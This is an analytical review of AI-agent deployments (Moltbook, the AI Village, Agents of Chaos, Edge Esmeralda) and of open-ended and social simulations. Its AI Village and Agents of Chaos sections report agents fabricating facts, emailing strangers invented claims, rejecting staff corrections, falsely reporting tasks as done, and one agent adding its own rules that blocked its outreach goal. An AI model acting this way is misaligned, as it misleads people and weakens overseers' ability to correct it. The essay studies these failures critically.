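The figures only partly support this. On 8 February, the rules limited new agents to three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours. New agents' average first-day activity fell 88%, from 32.9 actions to 4.0. But they still averaged 3.6 posts, which is over the limit, while their other actions fell from about 29 to 0.4, far below the comment limit. The flood of token commands peaked the next day. It probably brought in many agents that posted commands and never commented, which would explain these numbers better than the limits do.

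On 14 February, a new line in the instructions banned cryptocurrency promotion in the main community, m/general. Daily posts about cryptocurrency there fell by 83%, but their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, so its other posts must have fallen by about 79%. Something else evidently reduced activity at the same time.

The redesign of the checklist around 1 March gives stronger evidence. The new version included an instruction not to post just because some time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. It also made replying to comments on one's own posts the top priority, but the share of threads with a comment from the author stayed at about 13%. A new step for upvoting raised the share of comments with an upvote only from 4.4% to 4.8%. The data cover just four days after the redesign, so agents may have responded later.

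Since all agents downloaded the same files, there was no unaffected group for comparison.

The examples in the instructions may have mattered as much as the rules. Every sample post in the archived files was addressed to m/general, and 63% of all posts ended up there. The agents more likely copied the examples than agreed on a central meeting place, although without a baseline the figure could suggest such an agreement.

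### How much came from people?

People staged some of Moltbook's most famous moments. In one widely shared post, an agent seemed to urge others to develop a secret language that people couldn't read. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that people had exploited the site's poor security to create the post. The security company Wiz had found that the site's database was open to anyone and contained about 1.5 million access keys, so an outsider could post as almost any agent.

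Ning Li tried to estimate how common human involvement was by using the timing of posts. An agent that acts on a timer should post at regular intervals, while a person gives orders at odd moments. The measure of irregularity is

variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Suppose two agents both post every four hours on average. One has gaps of 4, 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, which gives a coefficient of variation of about 0.16. The other has gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 11, 0.2 and 8.5 hours, which gives about 1.2. The study classifies agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

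Only 9,838 agents, about 18% of the total, had the five posts needed for this calculation. Of these, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and the rest as unclear.

The method will misclassify many autonomous agents, because an agent doesn't have to post every time its timer wakes it. If it posts with probability p at each check, independently of earlier checks, its variation is

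√(1 − p)

An agent that posts at one in ten of its checks has a variation of 0.95, close to the threshold for human influence, even if nobody has intervened since installing it. To count as autonomous, it would have to post at more than three quarters of its checks.

The timer change on 5 February adds to the problem because it fell in the middle of the study. An agent with 10 gaps of exactly four hours followed by 40 gaps of exactly half an hour would have a variation of 1.17, so the method would class it as human-influenced even though it never missed a scheduled post.

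Irregular timing is also common among accounts that are plainly automated. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active accounts. One of the 99 had almost 59,000 actions with a typical gap of 0.012 seconds, which is too fast for a person to type. Their figures include comments as well as posts, so they aren't directly comparable with Ning Li's. A person who schedules posts at regular times can also be mistaken for an automated account.

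Ning Li used an outage to test the method. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and cancelled every agent's access key, so owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that people were operating the irregular accounts.

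A quick return shows that an owner was paying attention, but not that the owner wrote or ordered the posts. The dates are also inconsistent. The paper gives a shutdown at 17:35 on 31 January and a restart at 13:25 on 3 February, about 68 hours later. But Li, Li and Zhou recorded almost 20,000 agents interacting on 2 February, when the site was still offline by those dates. A restart on 2 February would fit both their data and the figure of 44 hours. If the analysis used 3 February, its "first six hours" began a day after agents had started to return.

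Another result in the same paper suggests the opposite. In the three days after the restart, 47.9% of classifiable accounts had regular timing, up from 9.2% before it. The paper attributes this to these agents not needing manual reconnection, but its argument about the first six hours depends on all agents needing it.

Ning Li also traced six topics that had drawn press attention back to the first account that mentioned each. The topics included claims of consciousness, hostility to humans and Crustafarianism, a joke religion about crustaceans. None of the six came from a clearly autonomous account. But the method could classify only four of the first accounts. Only 15.3% of all classified accounts counted as autonomous, so four accounts chosen at random would include no autonomous one about 51% of the time.

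All six subjects became less common after the restart. Hostile posts about humans fell most, from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%. The paper attributes this mainly to people no longer promoting them, but the novelty may simply have worn off. The platform's own instructions better explain why agents often wrote about one subject, "my human", since they suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with that day.

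The study's evidence of coordinated accounts is stronger. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in its dataset, nearly all on 5 February. When at least two of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. One person or group probably controlled all four with a script. Their share of all activity on the site was below 32%, because the dataset contains only some of the site's comments. In Li, Li and Zhou's larger collection, the two busiest of the four accounts wrote 18% of comments.

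The number of people behind the agents is hard to determine. Wiz found about 17,000 human owners for the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Zerhoudi and colleagues later looked at a different set of agents and dates. They found 106,916 X accounts linked to Moltbook agents, all but eight of them to a single agent, and concluded that nobody was running large groups of agents. But 71% of the X accounts had neither a profile picture nor a description, and at least half had no followers, so one person could have created many of them.

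Interviews can uncover some of what public records leave out. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (September 2026), researchers asked owners how their agents' latest posts had come about and whether they had changed the agents' instructions. The study presents people as the ones who keep their agents' posts novel. Owners may misremember, but they can describe steering that researchers can't detect from the timing of posts. For example, an owner can rewrite an agent's personality file once, and the agent will then post in its new character on its usual schedule.

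## What happens when groups of agents work among people?

On Moltbook, researchers had to guess which posts people were behind. In three other deployments, it is much clearer who could instruct the agents and what the agents could do.

| | AI Village | *Agents of Chaos* | Californian agent village |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 4 at first, 27 by August 2026 | 6 | 239 |
| Duration | Weekdays since April 2025 | Two weeks in early 2026 | Four weeks in June 2026 |
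| Access | Own computer, internet, Google account, group chat | Own virtual machine, email, chat server | Event calendar, directory, other residents' agents |
| Who could instruct them | Staff; at first, any viewer | Owners, though others could message them too | The resident each agent worked for |
| Main role of people | Employer and audience | Owner and adversary | Employer and partner |

### One goal and one group chat

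AI Digest, a British non-profit, runs the AI Village. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that staff usually set a new goal each week, add it to every agent's prompt and send one to four further messages. After about every 40 actions, the software prompts an agent to write notes on what to remember. These notes carry over from one goal to the next, and the agent has to shorten them when they get too long.

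The agents divide up work without being told to, though not always usefully. When staff asked them to elect a leader in January 2026, the agents running on GPT models instead ran a technical team for the election, according to *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident*. DeepSeek-V3.2 tends to appoint itself leader. Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) reports that it demanded status updates every 30 seconds while the agents were testing a video game they had built.

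In their first months, the agents raised about $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to a San Francisco park for a performance of a story the agents had written, Tekofsky writes in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* But a single agent might have done as well. When AI Digest gave a few of the Village's goals to one agent working alone, that agent was typically about as effective as the whole group, though Tekofsky gives no figures. One likely reason the group did no better is that weaker agents distracted stronger ones.

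A contest in which agents tried to complete as many online games as possible gives better evidence of a collective effect. Agents announced in the chat which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored more than they would have alone. When AI Digest repeated the contest without this sharing, each agent stuck with the first game it landed on. The comparison suggests that the chat changed what the agents chose to do. Few open deployments have such a baseline without interaction.

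### How the Village's errors spread

The chat spread mistakes in the same way. During preparations for the park event, OpenAI's o3 referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. The other agents accepted this, and each lost more than eight hours. AI Digest's timeline suggests that the agents had about 48 hours of running time for this goal, so each lost at least a sixth of it.

Staff can't always correct such errors. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes how the agents spent a day looking for a document they had made up. When people told them it didn't exist, the agents concluded that the people were trying to make them doubt their memories. Their only evidence for the document was their own record of searching for it and discussing it. One agent later wrote in a history of the Village that they "chose to trust their collective experience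 over official pronouncements". Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, adds that the agents usually accept corrections. Problems arise when a correction contradicts something that several of them have already recorded.

Repeatedly shortening an agent's memories makes this worse, because the agent may keep a conclusion but drop the doubts about it. In late 2025, the agents built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite rejection, probably an automated one. The agents recorded this as proof of the site's value and made a note to mention it in future emails. By the end of the campaign, they were claiming that Heifer used the site to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

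Few of the Village's false claims seem to have been planned. AI Digest searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent said it intended to make something up and then did so. Summaries can leave things out, so the true number may be higher.

Agents sometimes challenge each other, but not predictably. When GPT-5.5 proposed an inadequate plan for training a leader, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed at once and expanded it. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to support a performance measure that DeepSeek-V3.2 had invented. The Village's staff wonder whether a mixture of models might catch more cheating than copies of one model, but they haven't tested this.

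### Visitors, donors and strangers

Until the summer of 2025, anyone watching the Village online could write in the group chat. Visitors helped stuck agents, sent agents on random errands and sometimes trolled them. During a contest to sell merchandise, the agents fell for a campaign about surging "squirrel stocks", according to AI Digest's timeline, which was written by a language model and may contain errors. Staff closed the chat to visitors once the agents could manage without help.

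The agents may have lost donors as well as trolls. When they held another fundraiser in 2026, they raised only $510, although the models were far more capable. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) attributes this mainly to a smaller audience, since most of the first campaign's money came from people who were watching it. That is plausible, but the agents also behaved differently, aiming most of their promotion at other AI agents, which had no money to give. On one small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. Rules against contacting strangers also limited whom the agents could ask, so we can't tell how much of the drop in donations came from the smaller audience.

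Staff had introduced those rules because of earlier campaigns. In late 2025, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails promoting the benefits site and a game, most of which contained invented claims about partnerships or users. Only dozens arrived, because the rest went to addresses that didn't exist. The recipients hadn't agreed to take part and couldn't see the chat where the claims had developed.

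Agents must now get staff approval before contacting anyone new, and staff approve a message only if it would be of substantial value to the recipient. Some newer agents are stricter than the rules require. One GPT-5.6 agent filled its memory with its own rules against messaging anyone, even though its goal at the time was outreach to other agents. Persistent memory can evidently make an agent too cautious as well as too confident.

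### Twenty researchers and six agents

People in *Agents of Chaos* could also message the agents directly, but many were trying to make the agents fail. Twenty AI researchers made both ordinary and hostile requests over two weeks. Each agent had an owner who controlled its settings, and some of the researchers owned none of the agents they were talking to. The agents had few restrictions on what they could do on their own machines.

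The agents did little on their own initiative. People started most of their actions, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to act independently. Faulty software caused some of this, because scheduled tasks often failed to run, but the agents remained passive after the researchers fixed it. The group's behavior therefore depended heavily on what people asked for.

The study documents agents sharing useful knowledge, but also passing on unsafe practices and defamatory claims. Suppose one agent spends hours working out how to set up an email account, as one in the study did, and posts the steps in the shared chat. A second agent can copy them into its own files and skip the trial and error. From then on, the software may show those steps to the model whenever it acts. A careless habit or a false accusation can get into the second agent's files in the same way,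 unless the agent checks it first.

Checking is harder when agents report their own work inaccurately. In several cases, an agent said it had finished a task when the state of its computer showed otherwise. If a second agent stores such a report as a fact, the mistake affects both agents, and the second has no record of how the mistake arose.

Agents can also mistake agreement for independent confirmation. Kozobarich describes a case from the study in which two agents rightly rejected an attempt to deceive them, but both had relied on the same sign of a person's identity, which could have been compromised. If such a sign misleads an agent 10% of the time, a second agent that relies on the same sign adds no protection, because both will be wrong 10% of the time. If the agents used independent signs, both would be wrong only 1% of the time.

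The study can't easily show how much of the agents' similar behaviour came from contact with each other. The four agents on one chat server all ran on Kimi K2.5, and the two on the other both ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Agents that could talk to each other therefore shared a model, and might have developed the same habit independently. The researchers' logs can help settle individual cases, but mixing the models on each server would have helped more.

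### An agent for each resident

Edge Esmeralda is a temporary community in Healdsburg, California, where people stay for a few days to a month. In June 2026, its organisers offered residents personal agents that could read the event calendar, sign them up for talks and negotiate with other residents' agents. Residents could message their agents throughout, whereas participants in Anthropic's Project Deal couldn't intervene once trading had begun.

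The Chinese news site Huxiu covered the experiment in *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), whose title credits the agents with 147 successful matches. Huxiu and the organisers, in Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, both report 239 agents, 572 suggested meetings and 147 acceptances. Huxiu's summary describes the 147 as meetings in person, but the organisers counted a suggestion as accepted when the people involved began chatting. The organisers don't say how many of those people met.

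The introductions went through several stages.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Wishes that residents shared with their agents | 505 |
| Possible connections found | 9,688 |
| Suggestions shown to residents | 572 |
| Suggestions accepted | 147 |

A company called Index Network ran the matching. Its software looked for residents with compatible wishes, and their agents then discussed whether an introduction made sense. The residents heard about the introduction only if both agents agreed. Residents saw about 6% of the possible connections and accepted about 26% of those. In the successful cases, the agents' discussion typically took 4.9 seconds, and the two people typically took 20 hours to say yes.

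A lone agent couldn't have done this, because it wouldn't have known what other residents had told their agents in private. But a single program with access to all 505 wishes might have made many of the same introductions, so the agents may not have needed to negotiate. The organisers don't report how many poor matches the agents rejected that Index Network's software would have let through.

Information also spread without anyone arranging it. One resident told an agent that a trip to the coast would be nice, and the agent mentioned this to other agents. Another resident heard the idea from their own agent, posted it in the community's chat group and organised the trip.

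Each agent could serve its own resident well and still cause problems for everyone else. The agents used up the community's shared credit for running language models. Some residents received so many promising invitations that arranging to meet became a chore. Both problems resemble the overfishing in GovSim, though in the second the overused resource was people's attention.

Requiring human consent limited the harm from mistakes. Agents sometimes invented details about their own residents. One early user was surprised to read a made-up summary of themselves, but could spot the error. Residents could also decline suggestions that didn't suit them. The strangers whom the AI Village's agents emailed lacked the knowledge to check the agents' claims.

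Residents had less control over a $10,000 community fund. They created 82 AI representatives, each with its own stated values, to judge 35 proposals. In each of ten rounds, every participating representative estimated how much good different amounts of money would do for each proposal, and software combined the estimates to award $1,000. The money went to projects including a sauna, 3D-printer filament and a trauma-imaging study. Residents didn't confirm the final allocation before the software recorded it. One resident said their representative had voted much as they would have, and another corrected a vote. Asking all 82 owners to make the same estimates themselves would have shown how well the representatives reflected their views.

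Agents also wrote 469 posts on a forum that a resident had built, and worked on a constitution there. Huxiu calls this spontaneous, but neither report shows what the owners had asked their agents to do. Huxiu also reports that two agents that seemed to be replying to each other on 13 June were posting from the same account, so the number of names on the forum doesn't reliably show how many agents took part.

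Before the event, Edge Esmeralda (2026) predicted that residents with active agents would make more new acquaintances than those with inactive ones. The organisers' report doesn't make that comparison, which would be hard to interpret because sociable people may also use their agents more. Giving a random half of the residents their agents two weeks late would be a fairer test. The organisers now plan to compare activities led by people, activities led by agents with human approval, and a mixture of the two. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research on mixed groups, also proposes experiments that add pauses at a human pace.

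### People and machines in the same experiment

None of the three deployments compared mixed groups with groups of only people or only AI, but controlled experiments can. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), people and AI wrote stories in networks over many rounds, and the participants didn't know which stories came from AI. The researchers measured diversity by how much the stories differed in meaning.

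| Network | Average diversity | Change over the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Only AI | 0.880 | Fell by 0.034 |
| People and AI | 0.860 | Rose by 0.098 |
| Only people | 0.823 | Not given |

The AI-only network had the most diverse stories on average, and people rated its stories the most creative. The mixed network's stories started out less diverse but improved the most and were the most diverse by the final rounds, so a shorter experiment would have favoured the AI-only network.

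This doesn't show that the mixed network needed people in particular, because any second kind of writer might have helped, including a different language model. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* suggests two tests that could separate these explanations. Researchers could vary how different a group's members are, and they could put either a person or an AI in the same role under matching conditions.

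The second experiment measured cooperation. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) used a public goods game, in which each player decides how much money to put into a shared pot. The pot grows and is then divided equally, whoever paid in. Suppose four players start with 20 coins each and the pot doubles:

earnings = coins kept + (2 × total contributions) / 4

If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 40 coins. If one player keeps all 20 coins while the others contribute theirs, that player gets 50 and the others get 30. Each player gains by holding back, but if all four do so, each ends up with only 20.

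In the experiment, three people played ten rounds with a simple program. The researchers told some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. Separately, they varied whether the program always cooperated, cooperated only if others did, or contributed nothing and benefited from the others' contributions. People's cooperation depended on how the group behaved, not on whether they were told the fourth player was human or an AI.

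The program wasn't a language model and couldn't talk, so the result doesn't show how people would respond to an agent that argues or makes excuses. Players also saw only group totals, so they couldn't tell whether the AI or another person was responsible for low contributions. Residents at Edge Esmeralda, by contrast, often knew which agent had approached them and whom it represented, so they could blame either one. Repeating the game with each player's contribution visible would test whether people are less forgiving of an AI when they can see that it contributes little.

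## Does an open environment keep producing novelty where a closed one stalls?

In the story-writing experiment, the network without people lost diversity over time. Since the 1990s, artificial-life researchers have asked more broadly whether a world without outside input can keep producing new things. They call the continued production of new forms open-endedness, which *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) describes as novelty, functional complexity and adaptation developing together. Novelty alone is easy to produce, since a program that prints random letters keeps printing new strings.

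### The argument for openness

The argument starts from two early digital worlds. Tierra, created by the biologist Thomas Ray, contains short programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for computing time. Some evolved into parasites that exploited other programs to reproduce. Avida is similar, but researchers can also reward its programs with extra computing time for doing arithmetic. Hu and Rong argue from these worlds to open ones like Spore.fun:

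1. Tierra and Avida produced a burst of new forms and then stopped innovating.
2. Their rules and surroundings were fixed, so once the programs had adapted to them and to one another, evolution had nowhere to go.
3. Life on Earth, the main example of lasting novelty, takes in energy from the sun, and new forms have often arisen in response to changes in the environment.
4. Lasting novelty in an artificial world may therefore also require an environment that exchanges energy or information with the outside.

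Chen and colleagues also argue for language-model simulations in which agents and environments keep changing each other. They predict that such simulations will overtake fixed benchmarks as the main testbed for adaptive AI within a decade, but they review other people's systems and report no experiment of their own. An environment can also change without being open. POET, a system described in *TerraLingua*, makes its own tasks harder as its agents improve.

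### Why did Tierra stop?

According to Hu and Rong, studies found that Tierra and Avida "rapidly adapt to and exhaust the possibilities of a fairly simple environment". Standish used the same words in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* but introduced them with "It is thought", so the claim was a common opinion, not a result.

Standish measured the complexity of Tierra's programs, roughly the number of instructions that can't be changed without altering a program's behaviour. Over a run of six billion executed instructions, program length grew from 80 instructions to as many as 526. But none of the 26 types measured was more complex than an 80-instruction program from the start of the run, which scored 70. A 397-instruction program from late in the run scored only 34. This was a single run, and Standish warns that it was not especially long.

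Ray (1995), in *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, explains that selection didn't favor complexity on one computer because a program of 20 to 60 bytes copies itself faster than a larger one and so beats it. Other explanations have little to do with openness. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* mentions the small, uniform environment but also the "biochemical" base, meaning the basic parts the programs are built from. Ray, in *Selecting Naturally for Differentiation*, says the reasons are uncertain and suggests that the experiments may have been too small and short, or that computers may be a poorer medium for evolution than chemistry.

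Closed worlds don't always stall in the same way, either. Standish reports that complexity in Avida increased when researchers added a sequence of arithmetic tasks. The programs needed no outside input while they evolved, although a finite list of tasks will eventually run out. Hu and Rong themselves cite Channon's work, in which a closed world called Geb passed a statistical test for unbounded evolution, but only after the researchers filtered out noise.

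Ray also tried opening Tierra. The 1995 proposal was to spread it over thousands of computers on the internet, where it would use whatever processing time their owners left free. Programs could then benefit from sensing which machines were idle and moving to them, perhaps travelling around the planet to wherever it was night. *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms* (Ray and Hart, 1999) describes a starting program with ten "cells", or parts that run side by side. Two handled reproduction and eight gathered data about the network. According to Standish, the programs stayed multicellular despite mutations, but Ray's team didn't achieve the growth in complexity it wanted. This is an early result against the idea that openness is enough, since the network supplied both new information and changing selection pressure. However, the information was mostly about how busy the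 machines were.

Earth is also a weaker example than the argument suggests. According to Ray, life stayed single-celled for almost three billion years, even though the planet was an open system throughout. Ray also points to rainforests that grow on white sand, where hundreds of thousands of species have adapted mainly to one another. Once a world's inhabitants are complex enough, they may provide a changing environment for one another.

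*An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) concluded that no artificial-life model came close to the open-endedness of biology. Researchers therefore had no successful open model to compare with the closed ones that had stalled. Comparing Earth with Tierra, a closed model, can't isolate the effect of openness because the two also differ in age, size and chemistry.

### What does a closed simulation run short of?

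Even a closed simulation runs on a physically open system, because the computer draws electricity and gives off heat. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2015) adds that rising entropy, or disorder, doesn't immediately affect digital organisms unless designers build it into their world.

Nor did Tierra run out of possible programs. Each position in a program can hold any of 32 instructions, so the number of possible 80-instruction programs is

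32⁸⁰ ≈ 10¹²⁰

Tierra had tried almost none of these when it stalled. It probably lacked a reason for selection to favour more complicated programs over ones that copied themselves quickly.

An open environment could sustain novelty in two separate ways, by bringing in new information, such as news that agents use in their own texts, or by changing which behaviour succeeds. A news feed may have no effect on which agents survive, while moving the food in a sealed world changes which behaviour succeeds without bringing in any text.

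Language models make the shortage of information less severe. TerraLingua's agents begin with everything their model learned in training, while Tierra's programs began with little more than the ability to copy themselves. *TerraLingua* argues that older worlds often stalled because they gave evolution too little to build on, and that written text can express almost any structure or convention. Najarro and colleagues describe this training as a baseline that every generation shares. But the baseline doesn't grow during a run, so it may only delay a stall.

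The model's training also makes novelty harder to recognise. If an agent writes a constitution, the text may be new to the grid world, but the training data contained many constitutions. A useful baseline would be several thousand texts written by the same model outside any environment and scored in the same way.

### How TerraLingua measures novelty and inheritance

*TerraLingua* compares each new artifact with all artifacts from earlier steps of the same run. Its language-model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scores an artifact 0 if it repeats an existing theme or purpose, even in different words. An artifact scores 3 if its purpose is distinct but predictable, and 5 if it takes a completely new direction. Artifacts with an average score above 4.2 count as highly novel.

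The scores depend heavily on timing. "Hello, I'm alive!", written at step 0, scored 5 because there was nothing to compare it with. A request for energy at step 55 scored 0.2.

A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, traces the lineage of each artifact. It receives what an agent observed, remembered and wrote in its reasoning when the agent created or changed the artifact. It then picks ancestors from a list of earlier artifacts and assigns each link a confidence score. The analysis of lineage depth keeps links that score at least 0.7. For example, if one agent lists two food sites, a second agent copies the list and adds a third site, and another agent turns that list into a map, the map is two links deep.

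The complexity score combines the text's compressed size, the rarity of its words, how poorly GPT-2 (an older language model) predicts it, and how deeply its sentences are nested. The table's estimate of how fast lineages grew is the average maximum lineage depth divided by the average run length.

| Version | Highly novel artifacts | Average maximum lineage depth | Links per 100 steps | Average complexity |
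|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.21% | 175 | 10 | 0.68 |
| Long memory | Plotted only | 200 | 26 | Plotted only |
| No motivation | Plotted only | 152 | 10 | Plotted only |
| Creative | 0.19% | Plotted only | – | 0.73 |
| Unreadable artifacts | 0.12% | 51 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Abundance | 1.06% | 102 | 24 | 0.63 |
| Artifact cost | 0.98% | Plotted only | – | 0.60 |
| No personality | Plotted only | Plotted only | – | 0.68 |

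Most artifacts in every version scored 0. The researchers interpret the abundant version's results as noisy novelty, because it had more highly novel artifacts but shallower lineages than the standard world. Run length could explain both differences. The abundant populations lasted about a quarter as long, so early artifacts, which score high easily, would make up a larger share of the total. Their lineages also had less time to grow, and per step they grew more than twice as fast as those in the standard world.

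The creative version's 0.19% probably represents very few artifacts. If each of its five runs had little more than the 20 founding agents, the agents wrote roughly 1,000 artifacts in total, and 0.19% of that is about two. Two is surprisingly low, since the first artifact in each of the five runs should score high.

The strongest result is that artifact lineages grew more than three times as deep in the standard world, where agents could read artifacts, as in the version where they couldn't. This happened even though the standard world's populations died out sooner. Lineages still reached a depth of 51 when agents couldn't read artifacts and could build on earlier ones only through messages and their own memory. Some of the links in these lineages may be mistakes by the model that traced them.

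Deep lineages don't necessarily contain much innovation. Since most artifacts scored 0 for novelty, a chain of 175 links could consist largely of small updates to the same kinds of lists and plans. The complexity score can also be high for gibberish, which is hard to compress and hard for a language model to predict. Standish avoided this problem by counting only the instructions that affected a program's behaviour.

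### Did novelty continue?

*TerraLingua* reports novelty scores for whole runs but not how they changed over time, so the published results can't show whether innovation slowed down. A running total of highly novel artifacts would help, because it would rise steadily if innovation continued at the same rate, rise less and less steeply if innovation slowed, and go flat if it stopped.

The paper tracks complexity over time. Where agents could reuse artifacts, complexity kept growing or settled at a higher level, while in the version with unreadable artifacts it stayed flat or levelled off early. Complexity that settled at a higher level still stopped growing, and a limit of 500 tokens per artifact prevents the texts from growing forever. Some elaborate texts appeared late, such as a five-point plan for "grid domination" that an agent wrote at step 2,599 of one run. But the researchers chose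 this as an example, so it doesn't show how common such texts were.

A run of 3,000 steps covers at least 30 generations, because agents live for up to 100 steps. That is long enough to show that artifacts outlast their authors and that later agents build on them, but too short to show that the process would continue indefinitely, since Tierra and Avida also began with a burst of novelty. The standard populations also died out little more than halfway through the run on average, which doesn't necessarily mean that novelty had stalled.

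The judge could also make novelty appear to stall when it hasn't. It compares each new artifact with a list that can grow into the thousands, and a longer list is more likely to contain something similar. Researchers could check this by secretly adding unusual human-written texts at different points in a run. If similarly unusual texts scored lower later in the run, part of any decline would come from the judge.

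### Have open systems done better?

Spore.fun was designed to escape the limits of closed worlds, but Hu and Rong say its five generations did not demonstrate open-endedness. The experiment was also too short to rule out open-endedness. All the agents used the same language model, and the outside world could directly change only their memories.

Hu and Rong nevertheless see promising signs. They argue that the token economy kept opening up new possibilities, and that Adam's and Eve's lineages lasted long enough that they would pass a test designed to ignore short-lived variation, though they didn't run the test. Both lineages soon died out. Hu and Rong also ask whether agents that need their developers to protect them from snipers are really evolving in the wild.

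The market may also have rewarded much the same ability throughout. Traders were unpredictable, but an agent always needed to attract buyers quickly, just as a Tierra program always needed to copy itself quickly. New events in an environment don't necessarily favour more complex agents.

Moltbook was far larger and ran for longer, yet many of its posts were near-identical token commands. When agents did post something new, their owners may have supplied the idea. If so, those posts would still support the argument that outside information helps, but they wouldn't show that the agents had become more inventive.

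### What would a fair test look like?

Spore.fun and TerraLingua differ in their models, goals, population sizes and rules, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of openness. A better experiment would run four versions of one world:

| | Same selection pressure throughout | Changing selection pressure |
|---|---|---|
| **No new outside text** | Sealed world | Food and rewards change during the run |
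| **New outside text** | News feed that doesn't affect survival | News feed, and rewards that depend on outside events |

All four versions should use the same model, memory, starting population and computing budget, and people shouldn't steer the agents. The sealed versions should also receive a feed of the same length that repeats old news, because prompt length alone can affect survival. Recording the live feed and replaying it would let researchers repeat each version many times.

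The judge would need to compare artifacts with the incoming news as well as with earlier artifacts, or an agent could score high by copying a headline. It should also compare equal numbers of artifacts from each version, so that short runs don't look more inventive. Most importantly, the sealed world has to run until its rate of innovation clearly falls. If the rate doesn't fall within the time available, the experiment can't show that openness prevents a stall.

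## Do simulations predict what agents do outside them?

Researchers often build a simulation to learn about a place they can't reset. Some use agents to predict what people will do, and others to predict what the same kind of agent will do once a company deploys it. A simulation can do well at one of these and badly at the other. If the agents in a simulated town agree with everyone, they are poor models of townspeople. But those agents will probably agree with everyone after a company deploys them too, so the simulation is useful for finding that problem beforehand.

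Most published tests check whether simulations predict what people do. They still matter for deployed agents, because some of the design faults they revealed would also spoil predictions about agents.

### Simulated agents as stand-ins for people

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audits 576 simulations from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. PIMMUR stands for six requirements that a simulation should meet to support claims about human behaviour. For each one, the table gives an example of a design that breaks it and the share of simulations that met it, among those that reported enough to judge.

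| Requirement | What it asks for | A design that breaks it | Met by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents with different backgrounds or traits | Agents differ only in name and number of friends | 85% |
| Interaction | Agents that respond to one another | A single agent reads that ten others chose option A | 93% |
| Memory | Agents that keep and update a record of events | Each agent only rephrases the message it has just received | 84% |
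| Minimal control | A prompt that doesn't ask for the expected result | A study of fake news tells agents to show confirmation bias | 47% |
| Unawareness | Agents that can't tell what the experiment is testing | The prompt lists who likes whom and asks whether the agent's next opinion will be positive or negative | 38% |
| Realism | A comparison with data on people | Researchers check the results only against a mathematical model | 36% |

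91.1% of the simulations failed at least one requirement, and 14 met all six. Most of the failures were on the last three requirements.

To test unawareness, the researchers gave each simulation's instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked what the experiment was about. The models answered correctly 65.2% of the time. They recognised 84% of the strategic games, many of which are textbook experiments, and 62% of the simulated markets, but only 25% of the open-ended agent societies, a group of just ten studies. Worlds like TerraLingua may therefore be harder to recognise than games like GovSim's fishery. The audit lists Masumori and Ikegami's version of Sugarscape as easy for models to identify.

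These figures measure what a model can work out when asked, but an agent looking for food may never consider the question. The researchers also report that recognition has risen from 50.8% with older models, but that figure comes from a pilot study of 39 papers, so some of the rise could be due to the different mix of experiments.

The same six models classified 50.6% of prompts as pushing agents towards the result. This estimate is rough, since Gemini 3.7 Flash flagged about 27% of the prompts and GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72%. On 33 simulations that human experts also checked, the models' agreement with them was moderate (average kappa 0.49). The models often flagged personality traits, which the experts accepted as a way to make agents differ, so the true share may be lower.

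### What happened when researchers reran five experiments

The audit's most direct evidence comes from five published experiments that the researchers repeated with the faults removed.

| Experiment | What they changed | Original design | Revised design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | Removed the instruction to show confirmation bias | 56% of agents believed the story | 33% |
| Social balance | Agents had to infer relationships from conversation | 61% of groups of three were balanced | 34% |
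| Telephone game | Removed the instruction to pass messages on "as accurately as possible" | Messages kept more of their meaning | Meaning drifted faster |
| Following the majority | A discussion replaced a tally of other agents' answers | Odds of switching answers about 1.5 times as high | Fewer switches |
| Network growth | Agents chose friends after talking, without seeing friend counts | Exponent of 1.90 | Exponent of 2.13, not a significant difference |

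Most of these results don't fully support the abstract's claim that effects "often vanish or reverse". Without the instruction, a third of the agents still believed the fake news, and in the last experiment a few popular agents still attracted many of the friendships.

The social balance result should also be compared with chance. Under the theory, a group of three is balanced if all three are friends, if two friends share an enemy, or if all three are enemies. If each pair is randomly either friends or enemies, 5 of the 8 possible patterns are balanced (62.5%), so the original agents may have done no better than chance. If one agent can like another that dislikes it, only 5 of 64 patterns are balanced (8%), and by that baseline the agents in both designs did well above chance.

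The agents' written reasoning is better evidence that recognition affected this experiment. In the original design, agents often named the theory of social balance while deciding whom to like. In the revised design, an agent whose two friends were enemies of each other typically remarked that the situation was awkward and stayed friends with both.

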